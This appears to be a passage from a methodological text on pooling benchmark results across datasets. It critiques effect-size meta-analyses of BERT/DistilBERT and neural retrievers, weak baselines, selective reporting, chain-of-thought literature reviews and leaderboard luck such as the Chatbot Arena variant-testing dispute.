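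Sertkan and colleagues demonstrated their Ranger toolkit on the GLUE suite. The baseline was a classifier built on BERT, an influential 2018 language model, and the treatment was one built on DistilBERT, a smaller and faster model trained to imitate BERT. The effect size was the standardized mean difference, computed from right-or-wrong scores:

| Task | What the model decides | Effect | 95% interval | Weight |
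|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | −0.01 | −0.01 to −0.01 | 27.1% |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | −0.03 | −0.03 to −0.02 | 24.3% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 | 23.1% |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | −0.01 | −0.03 to 0.00 | 16.2% |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | −0.02 | −0.05 to 0.01 | 7.0% |
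| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.01 | 1.7% |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 | 0.7% |
| Summary | | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 | |

Sertkan and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT "decreases effectiveness consistently by 2%". But the effect is −0.02 standard deviations of the item scores, not a 2% drop. For right-or-wrong scores, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.30 at 90% accuracy and 0.46 at 70%. The average loss is therefore between about 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. They make the same mistake when they report the results for RTE and WNLI as "8% lower" and "11% higher". All seven tasks used accuracy, so using the raw difference would have avoided the problem.

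"Consistently" is also too strong, because DistilBERT did better on WNLI. That result looks significant, but WNLI's public validation set has only 71 questions. If the two classifiers disagreed on four of them and DistilBERT was right each time, the toolkit's formulas would give the published values, 0.11 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.22. Four wins out of four have a two-sided p-value of 0.125 by the sign test, so the normal interval overstates the evidence.

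The overall conclusion holds under the stricter Hartung–Knapp method. Recomputed from the printed effects and weights, the interval is roughly −0.034 to −0.003, wider than the published one but still below zero. WNLI accounts for nearly half of the disagreement this method measures, though it has less than 1% of the weight.

#### The two missing tasks

Sertkan and colleagues left out two GLUE tasks, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are), because the official metrics for both are correlations. They state that effect-size meta-analysis cannot be applied to such metrics.

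That is true of the toolkit's paired formulas but not of meta-analysis in general. A paired bootstrap, which Søgaard had used ten years earlier, would give a difference in correlation for each task, with its variance. These differences are harder to combine with the results from the other seven tasks, because a difference in correlation and a standardized difference in accuracy are in different units. For CoLA, the analyst can use accuracy, as on the other tasks, because each answer is right or wrong, and mention that it isn't the official metric. STS-B could appear separately in the table. Without these two tasks, the summary covers only seven of GLUE's nine tasks.

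#### The misprinted formula

The printed weights suggest that the misprint in the formula for $Q$ is only in the paper, not in the toolkit. The misprinted formula would give RTE about 6% of the weight instead of 1.7%, while the correct formula gives weights close to the published ones. Anyone who writes new code from the paper would still get the wrong result, and a follow-up paper already repeats the misprint.

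### A retriever's gain that depends on two collections

The second Ranger example compares two neural retrievers on collections that neither was trained on. The baseline is TAS-B, which represents each document as one vector. The treatment is Uni-ColBERTer, which also scores matches between individual words. The effect size is the raw difference in nDCG@10, and J@10 is the share of each model's top ten results that assessors had judged:

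| Collection | nDCG@10, baseline → treatment | Gain | J@10, baseline → treatment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 0.494 → 0.679 | 0.185 | 0.588 → 0.876 | 6.2% |
| Antique | 0.283 → 0.406 | 0.123 | 0.366 → 0.494 | 15.2% |
| DBPedia Entity | 0.385 → 0.416 | 0.031 | 0.512 → 0.559 | 16.4% |
| TREC Robust 04 | 0.418 → 0.447 | 0.029 | 0.858 → 0.913 | 15.3% |
| TREC Podcast | 0.295 → 0.320 | 0.025 | 0.719 → 0.704 | 13.4% |
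| TripClick | 0.139 → 0.148 | 0.009 | 0.260 → 0.278 | 16.8% |
| NFCorpus | 0.320 → 0.328 | 0.008 | 0.230 → 0.235 | 16.6% |

The summary gain is 0.05, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.07. Sertkan and colleagues call it "consistent and significantly positive".

A reader can compute the Hartung–Knapp standard error from a table like this without knowing any of the variances. If $h_i$ is a dataset's share of the weight, then

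$$SE_{HK} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum h_i (Y_i - M)^2}{k - 1}}$$

The standard error of the average gain is 0.021 here, instead of the conventional 0.014. With seven collections the multiplier is 2.45, so the interval for the average gain becomes −0.006 to 0.098, which includes zero. The prediction interval for a new collection is about −0.05 to 0.14.

Yet Uni-ColBERTer was ahead of TAS-B on all seven collections (two-sided sign test, p = 0.016). The results are compatible. Uni-ColBERTer probably beats TAS-B on most collections like these, but the size of its average gain is uncertain because two of the seven, TREC-COVID and Antique, differ so much from the rest. The plain average gain is 0.059 with all seven collections and 0.020 without those two.

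Those two collections also show the largest increases in J@10, and across all seven, the gain and the increase in J@10 have a correlation of 0.96. This could mean that missing judgments lowered TAS-B's scores. On TREC-COVID, assessors had not judged 41% of TAS-B's top ten results, against 12% of Uni-ColBERTer's, and unjudged results counted as irrelevant. But a better model would produce the same pattern, because only judged documents can count as relevant, so retrieving more relevant documents also raises J@10. Settling the question would require judging the missing documents. Until then, the safest figure is the gain of about 0.03 on Robust 04, where at least 86% of each model's results had judgments.

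Sertkan and colleagues chose collections with thorough judgments or many labels, a sensible rule that doesn't depend on the gains. But the J@10 values show that nearly three-quarters or more of the results on NFCorpus and TripClick were unjudged, so having many labels did not guarantee that they covered these models' results. The paper also calls this an evaluation on BEIR, although Antique, TripClick and TREC Podcast are not part of that suite.

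#### The same method on recommender systems

*Exploring Effect-Size-Based Meta-Analysis for Multi-Dataset Evaluation* (Sertkan, Althammer and colleagues, 2023) applied the toolkit to systems that recommend films and products. One comparison shows that the standard interval can fail badly when the gains are very unequal. Adding bias terms, which account for generous raters and popular items, reduced the error in predicted ratings on all seven datasets. The standardized reductions ranged from 0.03 to 0.58 on six of them and reached 3.08 on the seventh, a set of clothing reviews. The pooled reduction is 0.59, with a standard interval from 0.45 to 0.73, but the clothing dataset contributes 60% of that reduction. The Hartung–Knapp interval runs from an increase of 0.33 to a reduction of 1.51.

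The follow-up also says that confidence intervals "predict future outcomes in similar experiments", but that describes a prediction interval. In another of its comparisons, a method designed for ranking had an average gain of 0.03 in nDCG@10 over ordinary matrix factorization, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.05. Three of the seven gains in that same analysis are outside the interval. The gains were 0.05 to 0.06 on the three film datasets and −0.01 to 0.02 on the four retail ones, so the average describes neither group. The forest plot shows this split clearly, and Sertkan and colleagues rightly also report the two groups separately.

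### A checklist for reading a pooled analysis

1. Check that the estimate is in the middle of its interval. For ratios and correlations, do this on the scale the analyst used for pooling.
2. Multiply one dataset's standard error by the square root of its number of items. If the analysis was paired, this is the standard deviation of the item differences. A value larger than the spread of either model's own scores suggests that the pairing was lost.
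3. Find the unit before reading the size. A standardized difference has to be multiplied by the standard deviation of the item scores to become points.
4. List the datasets that are missing and find out whether the reason for leaving them out could depend on the results.
5. Recompute the interval with the Hartung–Knapp formula, using the printed effects and weights.
6. Remove the one or two largest gains and average the rest. In retrieval, also compare the gains with the change in J@10.
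7. If the claim is about new datasets, look for a prediction interval, and for datasets that share test items.
8. If the result is not significant, multiply the standard error by 2.8 to find the smallest average gain that the analysis had a good chance of detecting.

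## Pooling results taken from published papers

A retrospective meta-analysis uses table entries from other researchers' papers, usually two mean scores without a standard error. Those researchers chose the datasets, the baseline and the settings, and usually hoped to show a gain. If their choices biased the papers' results in the same direction, pooling the results won't remove that bias.

### Turning papers into a list of gains

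The analyst should set the search and inclusion rules before looking at any gains. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, studied chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They took all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 516 that mentioned the technique at least twice. Reading these by hand, they found 110 that compared it with asking for the answer directly. Those 110 papers supplied 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. In some of the papers the comparison was a side issue, so their authors had less reason to want a particular result.

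Each treatment then needs a matching baseline. Sprague and colleagues required the same model and the same dataset, and dropped methods that call the model several times or use outside tools. Where a paper tried several prompts, they took the best one on each side, which favors the side with more prompts. Suppose a paper tries five equally good chain-of-thought prompts and one direct prompt, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the five will appear, on average, about 1.2 points better than the direct prompt. Averaging the prompts on each side avoids this bias.

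Language models can now do much of the extraction. In *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to collect 18,127 results from 1,737 papers in a day, for under $500. They estimate that experts would have needed about 350 hours. Two doctoral students checked 40 of the records and found that 98.8% of the scores were correct, but only 86.3% of the labels for the prompting method. Measuring a chain-of-thought gain requires a pair of results with correct labels, so if the errors are independent, about a quarter of the pairs have at least one wrong label. Some of these errors may be harmless, such as an incomplete name, but an analyst should check the matched pairs by hand as well as the individual records.

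The next step is to find results that appear more than once. Researchers often copy a baseline score from an earlier paper, and scores that match to the last decimal are a good sign of this. Gains over the same copied run are not independent. Researchers also copy whole comparisons. For example, anyone who extracts every table in the retrieval literature will collect the gain of DRMM, a neural ranking model, both from its original paper and from a 2019 paper that reprints it.

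One paper may supply dozens of results. Sprague and colleagues have 11 comparisons per paper on average, and treating them as independent would let a few large papers dominate the pooled estimate. They also show averages for each paper within each type of task, which is a reasonable and simple solution. A three-level model that groups results by paper keeps the individual results.

### Missing standard errors

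In *Statistical Significance, Power, and Sample Sizes*, Sakai reviewed 1,055 retrieval papers from 2006 to 2015 and judged that 862 had a table that needed a significance test. Of these, 255 reported no test, yet 167 of those used "significant" or a similar word to describe a result. Another 565 ran a test, but only 200 gave an exact p-value or a test statistic.

An exact p-value is enough to recover the standard error. For a paired t-test on $n$ items, the analyst looks up the value of $t$ that gives this p-value with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, and divides:

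$$SE(D) = \frac{|D|}{t}$$

A gain of 0.030 on 50 queries with a two-sided p-value of 0.02 has $t = 2.40$, so its standard error is 0.0125. If the paper reports only that p was below 0.05, $t$ must be above 2.01 and the standard error below 0.015. Using 0.015 as the standard error gives the result slightly too little weight, which is safer than giving it too much. If the paper reports only that the gain was not significant, the standard error is above 0.015 and has no upper limit.

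For right-or-wrong scores, the accuracies alone set limits. The variance of the gain depends on the share of questions $b$ on which exactly one model is right:

$$SE(D) = \sqrt{\frac{b - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose two models score 70% and 65% on the same 200 questions. They must disagree on at least 5% of the questions, which gives a standard error of 0.015 for the difference in accuracy. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 44%, which gives 0.047. Two models rarely disagree more often than that, so the true standard error probably lies between 0.015 and 0.047. Wang's rule of thumb gives 0.034. The true value was 0.035 in the earlier example, where models with these accuracies disagreed on 50 questions.

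An analyst can run the meta-analysis with the lowest and the highest plausible standard errors and see whether the conclusion changes. The analyst can also weight all datasets equally and compute the confidence interval from the spread of the gains. This method requires no standard errors, but it can't separate real differences between datasets from sampling noise, so it gives no estimate of $T^2$ and no prediction interval.

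### Weak baselines

A baseline is weak if better methods were already available when the researchers chose it. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, surveyed 106 retrieval papers published between 1998 and 2008. Many claimed significant improvements, but their baselines often scored below the median of the systems originally submitted to TREC, and only a handful of results beat the best original system. In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a short workshop paper on the survey, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues report that Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, scored 0.248 in mean average precision on the TREC-7 collection, better than all but four of the results published since its release.

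Researchers have often cited this survey as proof that search stopped improving. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) show in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that this conclusion is too strong. Many of the surveyed experiments used short queries, while the best TREC systems in the survey's graphs had usually worked from much longer descriptions of what the user wanted. On two collections, most of the published results were better than those of the best TREC system that used short queries.

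*Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis for Robust04, a TREC collection with 249 judged queries. The reference method was BM25 with RM3, a form of pseudo-relevance feedback, at its default settings.

| | All 109 papers | 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median original TREC run | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| Best result below the median original TREC run | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
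| Best result below untuned RM3 | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |

Only six of the 109 papers beat the best run from 2004, and the highest score dated from 2009. The survey counted only papers that reported average precision, which excluded CEDR, a 2019 neural ranker that scored 0.538 in nDCG@20, against about 0.45 for RM3 in the team's own runs. The survey describes the years up to 2018 well, but its inclusion rule left out the best evidence that neural ranking was about to succeed.

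#### Do gains add up?

A technique that improves a weak baseline may not improve a strong one as much, because the strong baseline may already use the same information. For example, if feedback already finds the documents that use different words from the query, a neural model that finds the same documents adds little.

Kharazmi and colleagues tested this on diversification, which reorders search results to cover several meanings of an ambiguous query. They applied nine variants to 71 systems submitted to TREC between 2009 and 2011, grouped by their original scores. These are the numbers of systems that four of the variants changed significantly:

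| Variant | Weak systems improved (of 19) | Medium systems improved (of 42) | Strong systems improved (of 10) | Strong systems harmed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA-Select | 18 | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| xQuAD | 18 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| FLA | 8 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| MPT | 6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Seven of the nine variants did not improve any strong system. Kharazmi and colleagues concluded that gains almost never carry over to strong baselines and that only a comparison with the state of the art is convincing.

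Akcay, Altingovde and colleagues (2017) reproduced the pattern in *On the Additivity and Weak Baselines for Search Result Diversification Research* and found a cause for part of it. xQuAD has a setting that balances relevance against diversity, and the original study used one value for every system. With that value, xQuAD significantly improved three of the ten strong systems in the new experiment. Tuning the setting separately for each system raised that number to seven.

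Their detailed results also show how much information a count of significant results leaves out. Even with the single shared setting, xQuAD raised the scores of nine of the ten strong systems, and the average gain over all ten was 0.037. With only 50 queries in each test, three of those gains were significant. Tuning increased the average gain to 0.053, and all ten systems improved.

The grouping is also flawed because it largely separates the systems by year. According to Akcay and colleagues' breakdown by year, nine of the ten strong systems come from 2011 and 16 of the 19 weak ones from 2009. Each year had its own queries, so the strong and weak systems were largely tested on different queries. Kharazmi and colleagues themselves say that comparisons between different years of a TREC track are in effect invalid.

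Their second study, which reanalyzed a method for reordering tweets, avoids this problem because all 30 baselines ran on the same queries. The method improved nearly all the weaker systems but did not significantly improve any of the strongest, and in two of its three settings it made some very strong systems significantly worse. Gains over weak baselines are therefore unreliable evidence of gains over strong ones, although "almost never" is too pessimistic.

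#### A precise wrong answer

The results for DRMM show why an analyst can't correct for a weak baseline using published tables. Its original paper reported a score of 0.279 on Robust04 against 0.255 for BM25, a gain of 0.024. An analyst who noticed that RM3 scores 0.303 might conclude that DRMM is worse by 0.024. But when Yang and colleagues used DRMM to rerank the results of RM3, the score rose to 0.315, a significant gain of 0.012. Four other neural models gave no significant gain. Neither comparison of published scores gives the right figure for a search engine that already uses feedback, as RM3 does, so it had to be measured in a new run.

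Pooling more papers makes this error look more certain. Suppose a technique has an average true gain of 0.040 over the weak baselines that researchers use, but only 0.005 over a strong one. Let the true gains have a standard deviation of 0.02 across datasets, and each measured gain a standard error of 0.02. These are the intervals to expect:

| Papers pooled | Expected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
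| 5 | 0.040 | 0.015 to 0.065 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.028 to 0.052 |
| 80 | 0.040 | 0.034 to 0.046 |

Every interval excludes 0.005, and adding more papers doesn't bring the intervals any closer to it. The usual diagnostics don't reveal the bias because it is about the same in every paper. It doesn't increase $I^2$, and no single paper stands out when the analyst leaves out one paper at a time.

If some papers used strong baselines, the analyst can include baseline strength as a moderator. The baseline's score is a poor measure of strength because a baseline that happens to do badly on the sampled queries has both a low score and a large gain over it. Score and gain would therefore be related even if strength had no effect. It is better to code the baseline's features, such as whether it used feedback or was tuned.

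#### Baselines for newer models

For language models, the baseline includes a prompt, and papers often leave out its details. Half of the records in Park and colleagues' data don't give the number of worked examples in the prompt, apparently because the papers never stated it. The omission matters because adding examples to a chain-of-thought prompt raised the score by a median of 3.0 points, more than the median gain from chain of thought over direct answering, which was 1.3 points without examples and 0.9 with them. If a paper includes examples in the new method's prompt but not in the baseline's, most of the reported gain could therefore come from the examples.

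Few published comparisons give the baseline the same computing budget as the new method, which creates a similar imbalance. Sprague and colleagues point out that chain of thought generates more text than a direct answer, so a fair baseline would get the same budget, for example by combining the answers to several direct prompts.

In dense retrieval, even a standard baseline can be weak in one paper and strong in another, as BM25 was on ArguAna. For the tasks Tateno's HAKARI-Bench covers, an analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the strongest of 55 models as the baseline instead of relying on a baseline someone else chose.

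### Selective reporting

Researchers are more likely to publish gains than losses, and more likely to include the datasets on which their model did well. Published gains therefore tend to be larger than the true gains, especially on small datasets, where a result looks impressive only if chance has inflated it.

Suppose a treatment has a true gain of 0.010 on every dataset, the item differences have a standard deviation of 0.20 as in the running example, and researchers publish only significantly positive gains. On datasets with 100 items, the standard error is 0.020, so a gain must exceed 0.039 to be published. Only 7% of gains do, and they average 0.048. On datasets with 1,000 items, 35% of gains are published, and they average 0.017.

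A funnel plot shows this pattern by putting each gain on one axis and its standard error on the other. Without selection, the points form a symmetric funnel, narrow for large datasets and wide for small ones. Selection removes one side of the wide end. Analysts can correct for the asymmetry by fitting a line to the gains and reading off its value at a standard error of zero, where selection should have little effect. In this example, fitting the line against the standard error gives 0.002, which is too low, while fitting it against the variance gives 0.013, which is close to the true gain.

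Selection models describe the filter directly. In the simplest version, every significant gain gets published and other results have a relative chance $\omega$ of appearing. The probability density of a published gain is then

$$f(Y_i) = \frac{w(Y_i)\,\varphi(Y_i;\,M,\,V_i + T^2)}{\int w(y)\,\varphi(y;\,M,\,V_i + T^2)\,dy}$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density with the given mean and variance, and $w$ is 1 for a significant gain and $\omega$ otherwise. The software finds the values of $M$, $T^2$ and $\omega$ that best fit the published gains. If it estimates $\omega$ at 0.1, a non-significant result was ten times less likely to appear. The estimate depends heavily on the few non-significant results that did appear.

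These corrections can disagree, and the data rarely show which one is right. Bias-aware Bayesian averaging fits many statistical models, with and without an average effect, variation between studies and several kinds of selection. It weights each model's estimate by the model's probability, which depends on how well it predicted the data. For instance, if a model without selection estimates 0.040 and has a probability of 30%, and one with selection estimates 0.015 and has a probability of 70%, the average is 0.0225.

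In *Quantifying Evidential Rigor in Meta-Analytic Corpora*, Hester (2026) applied such an ensemble to 175 outcomes from published nutrition meta-analyses. Hester also ran an ordinary Bayesian random-effects analysis on the same data for each outcome, so that differences in software or study selection couldn't explain a change. The bias-aware estimates were often smaller, and many apparently meaningful effects lost clear support. Reporting both estimates would be good practice for benchmark results too.

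#### When the true gains differ

All of these tools become much weaker when the treatment helps on some datasets and harms on others, which is normal for benchmarks. The table repeats the example above with a true average of 0.010 in both rows. In the second row, the true gains vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.05:

| Spread of true gains | Average published gain, 100 items | Average published gain, 1,000 items | Corrected with standard errors | Corrected with variances |
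|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

In the second row, both corrected estimates are more than four times the true average. When the true gain is the same on every dataset, selection favors results inflated by chance, and larger test sets reduce this bias. When the true gains differ, selection also favors datasets on which the treatment really works, and larger test sets don't remove that bias. A selection model that includes $T^2$ can in principle correct for it, but the model has to infer the missing losses from the assumed shape of the distribution, usually a normal one.

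Funnel plots are also harder to interpret for benchmarks than for medical trials, which each have their own sample size. Every paper that uses the full Robust04 collection has the same 249 queries, so the standard error depends mostly on the dataset. Larger gains on small collections may be due to selection, or to those collections having more thorough judgments or harder queries.

Researchers also don't select results only by p-value. Sakai's 255 papers without a significance test can't have been filtered by p-value, but researchers could still have dropped datasets on which the new model lost. A selection model with a threshold at a gain of zero may therefore fit benchmark papers better than one with a threshold at p = 0.05. None of these methods detects weak baselines, which raise all the gains and leave the funnel plot symmetric.

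An analyst who has both published and unpublished results can check for publication bias more directly by comparing them. Park and colleagues repeated their chain-of-thought analysis with only the peer-reviewed papers in their collection. The average gain was smaller in seven of 11 task categories, whereas it should have been larger if reviewers favored large gains. Reviewers therefore seem to have added little bias here. The comparison doesn't cover results that researchers never wrote up.

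### Chain of thought in more than 100 papers

Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought helped mostly with mathematics and formal reasoning. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or following an algorithm), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it. Taking the best of several prompts could produce a bias larger than that 0.7-point difference.

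These are unweighted averages, and they describe the published comparisons better than they describe any population of tasks. The team assigned the task categories from descriptions of the datasets, without using the results, which is good practice. But it also looked at the ten largest gains outside the three categories and argued that several of those datasets involve hidden symbolic reasoning. That explanation needs a new test because the team arrived at it after seeing the gains.

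The team tested 14 language models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 41.6 on the harder MATH set, while commonsense questions showed almost no change. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. This split is suggestive, but it partly depends on the treatment, because a model that writes out its reasoning has more chances to use an equals sign.

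In a further experiment on why chain of thought helps, the models wrote a formal plan for each problem, such as a short Python program. They then either answered at once, worked through the plan step by step, or passed it to an external program that executed it. Working through the plan helped much more than just having one, and using the external program usually worked best. Chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly by letting models keep track of intermediate results.

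Park and colleagues repeated the literature analysis with their automatically extracted data, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro:

| Task type | Sprague and colleagues | Park and colleagues, all papers | Park and colleagues, peer-reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 14.2 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 | 14.6 | 13.5 |
| Logic | 6.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Park and colleagues describe this as a successful replication, and it is for mathematics and symbolic tasks, but the gain on logic fell by about two-thirds and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The range of models may explain the drop. Both analyses cover work from 2023 and 2024, so they probably share some papers, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two independent searches.

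The main change since then is in the baseline, because leading language models now learn during training to reason at length before they answer. Park and colleagues left out the first of these, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, because few papers had yet reported results for them. With such a model, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning adds little to what the model already does, and a prompt that asks for a direct answer may not switch the reasoning off. The gain of 12.3 points on mathematics is still a fair summary of prompting in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't measure how much reasoning helps a current model. Measuring that would require running the same model with reasoning on and off.

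### Accuracies without a common baseline

Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, pooled accuracies instead of gains. They searched for studies from 2022 that classified the sentiment of Twitter posts. From 411 records they kept 20 studies, which reported 195 accuracies. They used a three-level model to account for studies that reported several results.

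The average accuracy was 80%, with a 95% interval from 75% to 85%. About 71% of the variance was between studies and 29% within them. A prediction interval calculated from the published variances runs from roughly 47% to 99% for one new result in a new study, so the average gives little idea of what accuracy to expect.

Pooled accuracy does not show whether one model is better than another. Sorting posts into two sentiment classes is easier than sorting them into three, and a classifier that always predicts the most common class scores 80% if 80% of the posts belong to that class. Rohde and colleagues recognize this and call overall accuracy misleading. Pooling it has the same problem as averaging raw scores over different test collections. A multilevel model accounts for the dependence between results but does not remove the differences in difficulty.

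Their regression on model type comes closer to a comparison. Converted back to accuracies, its estimates are about 76% for classical methods such as naive Bayes and 86% for neural networks. This ten-point difference probably comes mostly from comparisons within studies, because many studies tested several models on the same posts and the regression has a separate term for each study. The difference may still be too large if researchers tuned their neural networks but ran the older methods with default settings.

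The effects of properties of whole studies are harder to estimate, because the full regression estimates 29 coefficients from only 20 studies, and many of those coefficients are for features that hardly vary within a study. For one category of tweet topic, the coefficient's interval runs from −16.4 to 15.8 on a transformed scale whose entire range is about 1.6.

An analyst could answer the comparative question more directly by choosing one classical method as the baseline, subtracting its accuracy from the neural network's within each study, and pooling the differences. This would use fewer of the 195 results. Studies that tested only one type of model could contribute a different gain, the model's accuracy minus the share of posts in the most common class, if they report that share. An analyst could also calculate the share from a confusion matrix, which shows how many posts of each class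 the model assigned to every class, but 77% of the results came without one.

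## What pooled gains can show about progress on leaderboards

A sound pooled gain supports the narrow claim that the treatment beats the baseline by about that much, on average, over these datasets or others like them. In the running example, the treatment leads by 0.026 on average over the five collections, with an interval from 0.011 to 0.041. More evidence is needed to show that the technique in the paper's title produced the gain, that the model is better at search in general, that the next collection will benefit, or that the field has advanced. Readers often infer these conclusions, which may all be true, from the pooled gain alone.

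### What caused the gain

A gain is the difference in score between two complete systems. If the treatment has a new architecture, more training data and a more carefully tuned prompt, the gain reflects the combined effect of all three. Pooling over more datasets measures that combined effect more precisely but doesn't show how much each change contributed. To estimate that, a team has to change one part at a time and pool the gain from each change.

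AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps, make this harder. An entry on an agent leaderboard combines a model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Suppose an old model scores 40 with an old scaffold and 50 with a new one, while a new model scores 46 with the old scaffold and 58 with the new one. A leaderboard that lists only the 40 and the 58 shows a gain of 18 points, although the new model adds only 6 or 8, depending on the scaffold.

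In a blog post, Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter attributes the difference to changes in OpenAI's setup that were perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tries to separate the contributions of the language model, the scaffold, the task and their interactions with a mixed model. When the mixed model used data from one benchmark at a time, its rankings were further from the ordinary leaderboard's on every benchmark. The paper doesn't treat this as a sign that either ranking is wrong. A single benchmark often has too few combinations of language models and scaffolds to tell their effects apart, so running each language model with each scaffold would help more than better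 statistics.

### Choosing the best entry

The model at the top of a leaderboard probably got there partly by luck, because its score is the highest of many uncertain ones. Suppose 20 teams submit equally good models, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the highest score will be about 0.019 above the model's true value. This excess is about 0.006 with two entries and 0.025 with 100.

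Errors on a shared test set are correlated, because an easy sample of questions raises every score. If the errors of any two entries have correlation $r$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. At the running example's correlation of 0.78, it falls from 0.019 to 0.009.

Entries are also rarely equally good. If their true scores have standard deviation $\tau$ and each measured score has an independent standard error $\sigma$, the share of the winner's lead over the average entry that is real is

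$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

on the assumption that both follow a normal distribution. With $\tau$ and $\sigma$ both at 0.01, the best of 20 leads the average entry by 0.026, and half of that is luck. With $\tau$ at 0.03, it leads by 0.059, and only a tenth is luck.

Pooling reduces this bias, because a mean over many datasets has a smaller standard error than a score on one. But it helps less if the claim is about new datasets. Suppose the 20 entries are equally good on average, but each suits some collections better than others, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Over five collections, the best entry will score about 0.021 above the average entry, even with unlimited queries in each collection, and that lead won't carry over to other collections.

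The same bias arises when one team tries more versions of its own model than of the baseline, as with the chain-of-thought prompts. The team can avoid it by choosing a version on separate development data and running only that version on the test set.

#### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which users see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two models' scores determines how often one beats the other. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited it using about two million of these comparisons. They found that some companies tested many variants privately and published only the best. Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4. (Some members of the team work at Cohere, which had its own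 models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.)

The paper gives two inconsistent estimates, both from its simulation, of how much this helped. In the text, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, but in the summary of findings, testing 10 raises it by about 100. The first figure implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of 27 points, and the second implies 65.

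Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, replied that the team had chosen this spread arbitrarily. Its own simulation used identical variants, so any advantage had to come from luck. After 50 tests and 3,000 votes, the best score was about 11 points too high. This is plausible, since 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests give a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 such scores should be about 14 points too high.

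*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on Arena's side, also objects that the original simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. It argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. The Decoder reports the reply that identical variants are unrealistic because versions of a model often differ in ability.

Singh and colleagues also tested two identical copies of one Cohere model on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. If the published margins of about 20 points are 95% intervals, the difference is 1.1 standard errors, which is ordinary noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors, so they may really differ.

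Both sides are right about different claims. Arena's figures show that luck alone adds little to a score, and new votes reduce its effect. If a score combines 3,000 votes from before the selection with 2,000 later ones, a bias of 11 points falls to about 7, and a score based only on the later votes has no such bias. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. But a company that picks the best of 27 different variants gets a real advantage over one that submits a single model. The published model may deserve its score, but the comparison is still weak evidence of whose training methods are better.

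Ordinary benchmarks don't keep collecting new votes, so luck remains in the score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resamples a benchmark's tasks and sorts models into tiers, which avoids giving first place to a model that may only have been lucky. Its results held up when the resampling kept the mix of software projects fixed. Resampling whole projects could change the ranks, but that test had only three projects, so it was only a sensitivity check.

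### Choosing the datasets

A researcher who reports only three of the running example's five collections can choose among ten sets. The average gain is positive in all ten, but it ranges from 0.007 for collections B, C and D to 0.047 for A, B and E.

When many models have similar scores, the choice of datasets can also change the winner. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked about 55 models by their scores on every subset of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners, and the top three models, in order, differed in almost all of them. However, many of the models were variants of one architecture, so some of these changes may reflect differences too small to measure reliably.

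*BenchScope* (2026) finds the same sensitivity in a leaderboard that averages six newer benchmarks. Two of them, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, rank models almost identically (a correlation of 0.96), so the average in effect counts the same information twice. Without MMLU-Pro, the leading model drops to fourth, although nine of the top ten models stay in the top ten. Moderate random changes to the benchmarks' weights put a different model first 19% of the time.

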